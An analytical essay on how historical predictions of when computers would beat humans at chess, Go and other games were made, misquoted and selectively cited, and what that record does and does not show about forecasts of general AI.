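# What errors in forecasting game-playing AI imply for forecasting general AI

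## The question, the record and the terms

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have predicted when a machine would beat the best human players at chess, and later at Go, poker and other games. Most of those events have now happened, so anyone can compare the predictions with the actual dates, which is possible for few other long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence.

People would most like to check forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and these forecasts disagree by decades. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he expected general AI, which he defined as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Researchers as a group have given later dates. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers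 in late 2023. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. *When Might AI Outsmart Us* (Henshall, 2024) compared that figure with the answers of 31 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, whose median answer in 2022 was a 21% chance of general AI by 2050.

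80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of experts has shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, counts the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without forecasts whose outcomes are known, nobody can tell how far to trust a method or a person. Past forecasts about game-playing AI seem to provide such a record, but people draw opposite lessons from them.

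### Two arguments from one record

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a machine, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an undated course page, presents such cases to help readers calibrate their expectations of current forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had encountered a more general argument that the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so today's projections are probably over-optimistic too. Henshall cited Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He wrote that this might tempt readers to dismiss Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who gave general AI a 50% chance by 2028, but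 he then presented recent progress as a reason not to.

The opposite argument, that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, starts from Go, a board game in which a player has around 250 possible moves a turn, against about 35 in chess. Programs had been near strong amateur level for years, and experts in computer games expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years off, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it would take about a decade. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, later recalled that nobody had expected a solution any time soon (quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*). Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same argument without Go in *The AI Risk Spectrum*,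 and treat this speed as a risk in itself because safety measures then lag behind.

Step by step, the argument for discounting today's forecasts is this:

1. AI researchers promised a chess champion within ten years and needed forty.
2. That case is typical: their forecasts usually name dates too soon.
3. The errors have a lasting cause, such as enthusiasm for one's own work.
4. The same cause affects today's forecasts of general AI.
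5. So general AI will probably arrive later than today's forecasters expect.

The argument for moving forecasts earlier has the same shape:

1. Experts put Go a decade away and it fell in two years.
2. That case is typical: expert forecasts usually name dates too late.
3. The errors have a lasting cause, such as a failure to allow for new methods or new money.
4. The same cause affects today's forecasts of general AI.
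5. So general AI will probably arrive sooner than today's forecasters expect.

The choice of case matters a great deal, because using one as a correction factor would turn a forecast of ten years into forty, and using the other would turn it into two.

### What both arguments need

Both arguments require that the forecaster said roughly what people now repeat, and that the later event was the one forecast. Muehlhauser checked the original sources of many early predictions and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. Simon's chess prediction made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing, as the text in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) shows. The outcome also differed from the prediction, because Deep Blue won a match against the reigning world champion but never held the title.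 Most people would accept that as close enough, but this is a judgment, and it is harder to make in other cases.

Even if the quotations are accurate, they may be unrepresentative. People repeat the forecasts that were badly wrong, so those forecasts are a poor guide to the usual error. Nobody would quote a researcher who had correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in seven years. Brundage (2016) made this complaint about Go in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, just before the Lee Sedol match. He knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the game's future, and thought the claim that superhuman Go was a decade away arguably rested on "cherry-picked" polls. About a year before the match, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at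 most. In a broader survey on AI milestones, experts were too early on six and too late on six, by the count in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. If errors generally balance like this, the second premise fails in both arguments.

Even a typical error justifies a correction only if something keeps producing it. For chess, one possible cause is what a 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating success with a simple system as the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. Forecasters could make that mistake in any decade. For Go, the most likely cause is an unforeseen increase in effort. DeepMind put fifteen to twenty people and a very large cluster of computers on a problem that much smaller teams had been working on. Coulom may have judged the difficulty of Go quite well and only failed to foresee that a rich company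 would take it up. In that case, his error carries over to general AI only if today's forecasters are also overlooking a large increase in effort, which is harder to believe because the richest companies already pursue general AI openly.

The step from games to general AI is the one people most often leave unstated. The first generation of AI researchers took it because, in an account by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human intellectual behaviour. Few would defend that belief today. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fair comparison between humans and game programs, relays the criticism that AlphaGo could not cope with variations of Go without further training. But the two arguments need only the claim that forecasters go wrong about general AI in the way they went wrong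 about games, which might be true even if skill at Go had nothing to do with general ability. The claim might also be false, because "general AI" covers several targets, whereas success at a game is defined by winning. In the survey with the 2047 median for HLMI, the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year difference partly to the second target's requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A forecaster who is wrong about general AI may therefore be wrong about what will count as general AI, a kind of error that does not arise in forecasting chess.

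The arguments also conflict, because one population's forecasts cannot be too early most of the time and also too late most of the time. The direction of the error could, however, have changed over time. On Muehlhauser's reading of the history, many experts learned from the early failures, and after about 1973 few of them discussed anything like HLMI as a medium-term prospect. Early forecasts might then have tended to be too early and later ones too late, because later forecasters were reacting to the embarrassment of their predecessors. This is a conjecture, and two anecdotes are far too few to test it. Even if it were true, we would not know which group the forecasters of 2026 resemble.

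### What the programs achieved

A game milestone is a stated level of play in a named game, usually beating the best humans. People can forecast when AI will reach it and later check whether they were right. "Beating" the best humans can refer to rather different achievements.

| Game | Year | System | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games |
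| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Poker, two players (heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em) | 2017 | Libratus | Beat four specialist professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Poker, six players (no-limit Texas hold'em) | 2019 | Pluribus | Won at tables of five professionals over 10,000 hands |
| StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game | 2019 | AlphaStar | Reached the top league of the public ladder, above 99.8% of ranked players |
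| Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and alliances | 2022 | Cicero | Finished in the top tenth of players with more than one game in an online league |

The last two rows are weaker results than the first four. AlphaStar outranked nearly all StarCraft II players, but not the best professionals, and AI Impacts (2020) rates AI as high professional at StarCraft, compared with "superhuman" at chess and Go. Cicero did well in a league of ordinary enthusiasts. Counting all six rows as victories over the best humans would make the record look more uniform than it is.

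The years in the table can also make progress look faster than it was. AI Impacts estimates that going from beginner to superhuman play took around fifty years in chess and over thirty in Go. People who say that Go "fell in two years" are counting from a forecast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces the work on Go back to a 1970 dissertation by Albert Zobrist.

### Terms for judging a forecast

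A forecast is *too soon* if the date it gave was earlier than the event, and *too late* if the date was later. For example, a forecast made in 2000 that a program would master a game in 2010 was too soon if none did until 2025. These terms are clearer than "optimistic" and "pessimistic", which mix up the date with the forecaster's feelings about it.

The *error ratio* measures how far off the date was. It is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, both counted from the day of the forecast:

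error ratio = (year of event − year of forecast) ÷ (predicted year − year of forecast)

In the invented case, the predicted wait is 10 years and the actual wait is 25, so the ratio is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecast date was too soon, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. If the program had arrived in 2004, after 4 years, the ratio would have been 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. These two errors are proportionally equal, since 2.5 is 1 ÷ 0.4, although one is a miss of 15 years and the other of 6. An ordinary average of ratios is therefore misleading. The average of 2.5 and 0.4 is 1.45, which suggests a tendency to predict arrival too soon. The geometric mean, which is the square root of 2.5 × 0.4, is 1 and shows no tendency in either direction.

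If the program had still not appeared in 2026, the ratio would be at least 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6, with no upper limit yet. Dropping such cases because they have no final date would remove some of the worst too-soon forecasts and make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Wording causes a smaller problem. "Within ten years" sets a latest date and "at least ten years" an earliest one. Treating either phrase as "in ten years" will, if anything, understate the error when the event comes after the latest date or before the earliest one.

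*Resolution* is the decision whether, and when, a forecast event has happened. In Go, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the champion Ke Jie in 2017. A forecast about "beating a professional" therefore resolves in 2015, and one about "beating every human" no earlier than 2017. General AI has no equivalent match, so forecasters have had to improvise a test. The 31 superforecasters, for example, estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by a certain date.

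The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives one milestone an 80% chance of happening by its deadline and another a 30% chance, and only the first happens. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their mean, 0.065. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Simon gave no probability for his chess prediction, so it has an error ratio but no Brier score.

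A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to predict a new one. AlphaGo belongs both to the class of board-game programs and to the class of projects that a large company decided to fund, and a forecaster who uses one class may expect a much longer wait than one who uses the other. Much of the disagreement between the two arguments is about which class general AI belongs to.

Deciding between them requires tracing the famous quotations to their sources, compiling a list of forecasts without selecting them to support a conclusion, and scoring those forecasts. The scores then need correcting for investment and misjudged difficulty before one can ask whether games resemble general AI and how much a single milestone should change a forecast.

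## Tracing the famous predictions to their sources

Most people meet an old forecast as one sentence with a name and a year attached, often copied from someone who had copied it too. Checking it takes four steps:

1. Find the earliest printed or recorded source, and note the date and the occasion.
2. Read the sentences around the quotation, to see which event the speaker meant and how firmly they committed themselves.
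3. Find out the speaker's field, because an outsider's guess is weak evidence of what AI researchers believed.
4. Separate the prediction from any condition attached to it, and from jokes.

The grades below apply to the versions of quotations that people repeat. A quotation is *sound* if the speaker made the forecast and the repeated version keeps its meaning. It is *altered* if people have changed the speaker, wording or sense of a real statement. It is *doubtful* if there is no good evidence that the supposed speaker or group ever made the forecast.

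| Version people repeat | What the evidence supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | The same, with an exception if the rules barred computers | Sound |
| Simon, 1960: machines will do all human work within twenty years | Machines will be technically able to, but people will keep some of the jobs | Altered |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970: a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | A quotation that Minsky denied, in an unreliable article | Doubtful |
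| AI experts, 1997: a hundred years for Go | One astrophysicist who liked Go said it might take that long | Altered |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014: about ten years for Go | "Maybe ten years" for a win without a handicap | Sound |
| Experts in general: AlphaGo came a decade early | Coulom's estimate, one specialist's later account of his own views, and real but undated surprise | Doubtful |

### Simon in 1957 and 1960

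Simon made his chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in an address at the banquet of a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), explaining that they had produced its content together. The chess forecast seems to have been serious, since it was one of four predictions with the same ten-year deadline. Another was that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having real aesthetic value.

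People often leave out the forecast's proviso, which AGIRecord, an online catalogue of AI predictions, gives as "unless the rules bar it from competition". The proviso does not explain why the forecast failed, because the strongest chess programs in 1968 still played well below master level.

Some retellings also get the date wrong. AGIRecord dates the prediction to 1958, the year it was published, and its deadline to 1968. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page keeps the proviso but places the forecast in a 1956 presidential address. Each error moves the deadline by only a year, which hardly matters because the event took forty years.

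Applying Simon's ten-year timeline to another claim from the same talk would be a more serious mistake. Muehlhauser quotes Simon as also saying that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no date for that, and Muehlhauser finds it unclear what he meant.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The quotation is genuine, but it comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide the work, and it begins with the word "Technologically". The next sentence begins with "Economically" and lists the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

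Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary is still better off hiring one and spending the time operating. Similarly, people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, if the machines were more valuable doing other work.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been talking about anything like HLMI. That seems right, because HLMI would have to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon expected people to remain the economical choice for some jobs. But the passage softens his claim about capability much less, because comparative advantage applies even when one side can do everything better. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980 and that employers would still want people. His forecast of capability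 was far too early, but people misrepresent the quotation when they use it to show that he expected machines to take over all work.

### Minsky in *Life* magazine

On 20 November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years and reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that when he asked other researchers about this timetable, many thought it a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

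Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, in which Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently repudiated the statement when he saw it in print and McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach had described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, but according to Raphael, the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

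Some of the evidence against Darrach is independent of the recollections of people he had annoyed. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also claimed that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get along a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Minsky never said it. People have a motive to disown a failed forecast, although Minsky objected at once, three years before the earliest of the dates. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of his rebuttal. Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy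 saying anything similar dates from 1977. Minsky's expectations in 1970 are therefore uncertain, and nobody should use the *Life* quotation as evidence of them.

Minsky's own publications are a better source. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was also too early on any ordinary reading, but a generation is much longer than three to eight years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Darrach's claim that researchers were asking for fifteen years may have been true of the people he met, but it was not true of the field as a whole.

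### A hundred years for Go

The longest of the famous Go forecasts comes from The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published on 29 July, about two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The forecast was made by Piet Hut, whom the article correctly identified as an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game. Hut told the reporter that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, and perhaps longer, because the programs played so badly that any reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat all of them within a few months.

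The reporter also talked to people who wrote Go programs. David Fotland, the author of one of the strongest, said that brute-force searching was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play "smart like a person". Chen Zhixing, whose program had won several international competitions, called Go the highest intellectual game. The reporter didn't quote either of them, or two graduate students working on the problem, giving a date.

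The article ends with a joke that could be mistaken for a second forecast of a hundred years, this one by programmers. A foundation had promised $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion, and the offer was to expire in 2000. The reporter wrote that Go programmers were hoping for an extension of "another century or two".

Successive retellings turned Hut's remark into the opinion of AI experts. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* omits his name and attributes the hundred-year estimate to the *Times* article itself. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, someone posted the old article on Reddit, and Tech Insider (2016) ran a story based on it, saying that AI experts in the 1990s had thought Go would take at least another century. The story's only evidence was Hut, whom it correctly identified as an astrophysicist a few paragraphs later.

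In an April 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the original reporter called Hut's view "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997. This is some evidence that others agreed with Hut, but the reporter was recalling it nineteen years later, and no one else in the 1997 article gave a figure. Hut accepted that the prediction was his and said he had been "way off".

David Levy, who has spent most of his adult life on game-playing programs, is a better source for what a specialist expected. He wrote about his forecasts in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Since then he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that world-champion level would take until about 2035, a date about sixty years earlier than Hut's. He reported this forecast after it had failed, so its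 exact wording is uncertain, but he had little reason to invent a mistake. In the same column he also claimed a success, saying that an old article of his had picked 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning world chess champion.

### Coulom's ten years

Coulom's estimate comes from Alan Levinovitz's *Wired* article *The Mystery of Go* (2014). According to the American Go E-Journal (2014), the article was published on 12 May and prompted by that year's UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament whose two finalists go on to play a human master. In such matches the program received a handicap of free stones on the board at the start. Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom replied, "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions.

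This quotation passes every check. Coulom knew the field, the question was clear, and a journalist printed his answer within weeks. But the answer was one man's reluctant guess, and it was about winning an even game, which is a lower standard than beating the world's best player.

Writing in *Wired*, Levinovitz suspected that ten years was too short. To show how unreliable such estimates were, he mentioned that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had said "much the same thing" in 2007. Ten years from 2007 is 2017, only a year or two after AlphaGo's first victories, so Hsu's forecast was rather good if Levinovitz summarised it fairly. Hsu was less accurate about the method, because he doubted that Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a position by playing out many games from it at random, would have a significant role in a program that could beat the best players. AlphaGo relied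 on a search of this kind, combined with neural networks.

Big Think then summarised the *Wired* article, writing that "experts" predict computer "dominance" in Go is "at least" ten years away. The estimate in the article came from one person, Coulom, and was a hesitant central guess about an even game rather than a minimum for dominance. The summary also gives a reason for the prediction, that the moves of top professionals are hard to predict. In *The Mystery of Go* that finding comes from Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist, and Levinovitz does not connect it with Coulom's estimate.

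### The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early

DeepMind's researchers announced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The paper called the program's victory over Fan Hui, a professional, a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away" and cited a 2000 work by Jonathan Schaeffer, a 2002 work by Martin Müller, and Levinovitz's article.

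The first two sources are too old to support the claim much. Anyone who wrote in 2000 or 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away was right, since it happened in 2015. To show that AlphaGo was ten years early, Schaeffer and Müller would have had to name a date around 2025. In *Go-bot, go*, published shortly before AlphaGo, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, but they gave no year. They said that progress had slowed after rapid gains from about 2005, but described researchers as still optimistic. The remaining support for the claim is Levinovitz's article, which quotes Coulom's "maybe ten years" and paraphrases Hsu.

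The claim soon appeared without even these references. In *AlphaGo*, a blog post published the day before the paper, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that "experts" had predicted it would take at least another ten years, without naming any. They also raised the standard from beating a professional to beating one of the world's "elite group" of professionals. Hassabis (2016) covered much of the same material in a second *AlphaGo* post that day but left the claim out.

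Journalists repeated the claim with small changes. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* attributed it to "many", and the same magazine's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* attributed it to nobody in particular. Engelking, in *Go, Go AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had considered even 2030 a stretch, but did not name any. DeepMind's current version is stronger than the original. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page states that the program beat a world champion a decade before experts "thought possible", and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, used the same phrase about "many experts" on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match. Coulom never said that an earlier date was impossible, and someone who guesses ten years may well think there is a fair chance of five.

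Some researchers were surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions on the day the paper came out. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. These statements are better evidence than the newspapers because both speakers knew the field. But both spoke after the result, and neither pointed to a forecast written down beforehand.

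Other people had expected the result sooner. Michael Bowling had allowed five years at most. Brundage also mentions Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage and others had publicly objected to Coulom's estimate before DeepMind announced its result. According to one of the people Brundage cites, game-AI specialists at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Nobody polled all these people, and their median estimate might have been ten years or five.

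In the same announcements, Silver and Hassabis quoted Lee Sedol, two months before his match, as "confident that I can win". There is no reason to doubt the quotation, but it is a player's view of his next opponent, given to publicize the match, so it is weak evidence of how people forecast AI. The AI researchers who commented that week were more cautious. Stuart Russell told Conn that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

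### The two arguments without the doubtful items

Simon did predict a chess champion within ten years, so the argument for discounting today's forecasts still has its main example. It can no longer use the *Life* quotation, which contained the most embarrassing number in the early record, but several well-documented forecasts can replace it. One is Minsky's statement of 1967. Another, quoted by Muehlhauser, is the mathematician I. J. Good's 1962 guess that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science by 1978. By 1970 Good had moved his date for a machine more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years. All these forecasts were too early, though by less than the *Life* quotation suggests.

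They are also forecasts of general AI, so anyone arguing that such forecasts predict it too soon can cite them directly and leave chess out. But they come from a handful of founders, and other respected people disagreed at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future".

The evidence does more damage to the argument for moving forecasts earlier. The argument's first premise was that experts thought Go was a decade away, but the sources show that one leading Go programmer guessed ten years and said he disliked guessing. Levy, by his own later account, expected a longer wait, while Bowling, Yamashita and probably Hsu expected roughly what happened. This shows that some well-informed people's forecasts for Go were much too late, but it does not support the second premise, that experts'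 forecasts usually are. The surprise that Rossi described does not support it either, because people can be surprised by an event whether they expected it in five years or fifteen.

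## Building a list of forecasts that was not chosen for its conclusion

David Levy made at least three conflicting forecasts about a computer becoming world chess champion. In 1973 he wrote that the idea belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book", according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. In 1986 he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985, extended the line and arrived at 1994. In a 1989 survey he predicted 2014. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, gives the last two forecasts, which Levy had published in a 1991 book with Monty Newborn.

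Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. A writer could quote the 1986 forecast to show that experts expect too much of computers, or the 1989 forecast to show that they expect too little. Both quotations would be accurate. The bias comes from choosing which forecasts to include, so checking the sources, however carefully, would not remove it.

### Selective citation on both sides

People who think forecasters expect general AI too soon tend to cite Simon's chess prediction. AGIRecord's entry on that prediction, *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, includes the heading "Why it is considered incorrect". A catalogue whose entries all use that heading has no natural place for a forecast that came true. The entry also leaves out later computer chess forecasts that were too late, such as Levy's forecast of 2014. The title of the course page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* limits it to one kind of error.

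Quotations about chess can also support the other side. Kasparov was asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, did it ten months later. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, opened their article about the machine with Kasparov's answer. Hsu himself had predicted in 1989, in the survey that Levy also answered, that a program would beat the world champion in 1994, which was three years too early.

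More recent arguments for expecting AI early usually rely on Go. Hassabis's 2026 claim that AlphaGo came a decade early leaves out the forecasts of Bowling and Hsu, and those of Simon and everyone else who expected too much of game programs. Grey and Segerie's 2025 argument avoids this problem because it does not use Go, but the problem returns if a reader supplies AlphaGo as the obvious example.

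Critics of the AlphaGo story also choose forecasts that support their view. Brundage answered the story with forecasts from Bowling and Yamashita that had turned out nearly right. He cited them after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so they can't show what the typical expert believed.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held a celebration in San Francisco for the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. ACM (2012) announced in the programme that 34 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, had agreed to take part, and it later put the audience at over 1,000. On the first afternoon Ken Thompson, who invented the Unix operating system and was a pioneer of computer chess, sat on a panel about systems research and engineering.

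During the discussion, someone asked Thompson when computers would beat people at Go. He recalled that at a world computer chess championship in about 1980, somebody had asked the participants when a computer would beat the world champion. He said he had answered 2011 and everyone else had been far too optimistic. He was very pessimistic about Go as well.

The moderator then polled the audience, counting down from around a century in ten-year steps. Hands went up at various points, including a fair number at ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man raised his hand, and people laughed. Asked to explain, the man talked about progress in analyzing facial expressions and said he thought the problem would be solved within ten years, to which the moderator replied, "Spoken like a true poker player."

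AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later, and Lee Sedol the following March. The audience included some of the most distinguished computer scientists alive, and almost everyone in it was wrong, just after hearing a warning against optimism. The one person who chose the right answer gave a reason unrelated to Go.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, though the story appeals to people who think experts are too cautious. "Ninety years" could mean "in about ninety years" or "at some time in the next ninety", and the audience seems to have taken it both ways. Under the second reading, someone who expected a win in eight years could raise a hand at ten, then might have lowered it at "less than ten", thinking that the moderator meant something much sooner. The target was also vague, since the best programs were already beating good amateurs.

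Many people in the hall never raised a hand. They may have thought that Go would take more than a century, had no opinion, or preferred not to state one in public. Counting down from a large number could also have made the estimates longer, because the audience heard the long waits first and could see their neighbours agreeing to them. The Turing Award winners had won for work on subjects such as cryptography, compilers and algorithms, and few of them had any reason to know that Zen, a leading Go program, had beaten a top professional that March with a four-stone handicap.

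Despite these faults, the vote shows that very few people in the hall were willing to say publicly that a program would beat the best human Go players within ten years. It does not provide a median forecast, and it provides little evidence of what specialists expected.

### Did the last error cause the next one?

The order of events in San Francisco fits the idea that forecasters overcorrect for their last mistake. Thompson reminded the audience that forecasts for chess had been too early, and the audience then predicted dates for Go that were too late. But nobody polled the audience before he spoke. They might have given the same answers without his reminder, because Go had a reputation for being hard.

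Thompson's own record is a better test, since he had applied the same caution to chess. If he meant that a computer would win in about 2011, he predicted a wait of 31 years from 1980. The actual wait was 17 years, which gives an error ratio of 0.55. A forecast of 1990 would have had a ratio of 1.7, a slightly smaller proportional error, and would have missed by half as many years. Thompson's caution therefore did not make him more accurate than a moderately optimistic colleague would have been.

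Thompson may also have remembered his colleagues as more optimistic than they were. At the North American computer chess championship in 1982, specialists predicted how long it would take a computer to beat the world champion. Newborn said five years, the tournament director Michael Valvo said ten, the Spracklens, who wrote the program Sargon, said fifteen, and Thompson said more than twenty. The most common prediction was around 2000. It happened in 1997, so the Spracklens were exactly right and the most common prediction was about three years late. This was a different tournament from the one in Thompson's story, so the story may still be accurate, but computer chess specialists as a group were not wildly optimistic in those years.

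Other forecasters went wrong for reasons unrelated to past embarrassment. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the 1989 survey. By March 1993 he had moved his date to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent a couple of years failing to get his program to distinguish strong isolated passed pawns from weak ones. His revision was thoughtful and based on direct experience, but it made his forecast less accurate. Steven Edwards' forecast was too early. He won a $50 bet that a program would reach senior master level by the end of 1990, then bet his winnings that one would reach world champion level by the end of 1995, which was two years too soon. Phelps and Whitley's discussion contains both men's accounts.

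Forecasts of general AI allow a rougher test over a longer period. If researchers had kept correcting for earlier failures, later forecasts should predict longer waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains six forecasts made before 1980, and all six predicted waits shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each forecast were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. After that there is little trend. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the length of the predicted wait is only 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This pattern would fit a single correction after the early failures, but not a continuing swing between errors in opposite directions. However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a swing to appear.

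### How forecasts go missing

People remember striking errors. In a 2009 podcast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he was radically uncertain about when superhuman AI would arrive, and that for all he knew it could be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he describes critics ridiculing him for this on Twitter years later. He accepts that he should have taken earlier dates more seriously. But he had described a very wide range, and his critics remembered the figure at the far end of it.

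Accurate forecasts make poorer anecdotes than mistaken ones. In June 1989 John McCarthy wrote that programs able to defeat the world champion under normal match conditions were plausible within ten years, and that they would probably use special chess hardware. Deep Blue did so eight years later, using such hardware. McCarthy's forecast is as well documented as Simon's and concerns the same milestone, but someone looking for embarrassing forecasts would have no reason to quote it.

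Many cautious researchers never publish a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how quickly the field would reach anything like HLMI, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, to share their optimism. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see the progress they expected. He said only that he did not know what was going to happen, so a list of dated forecasts would leave him out.

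AI Impacts estimated the size of this effect by comparing surveys with voluntary public statements from similar groups of people. Researchers answer a survey because somebody asks them, so those with exciting views are less overrepresented. About half the surveys gave dates around a decade later than the statements did, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Surveys still have a selection bias, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts that bias at decades, so even a perfect survey of the field would give dates that are too early.

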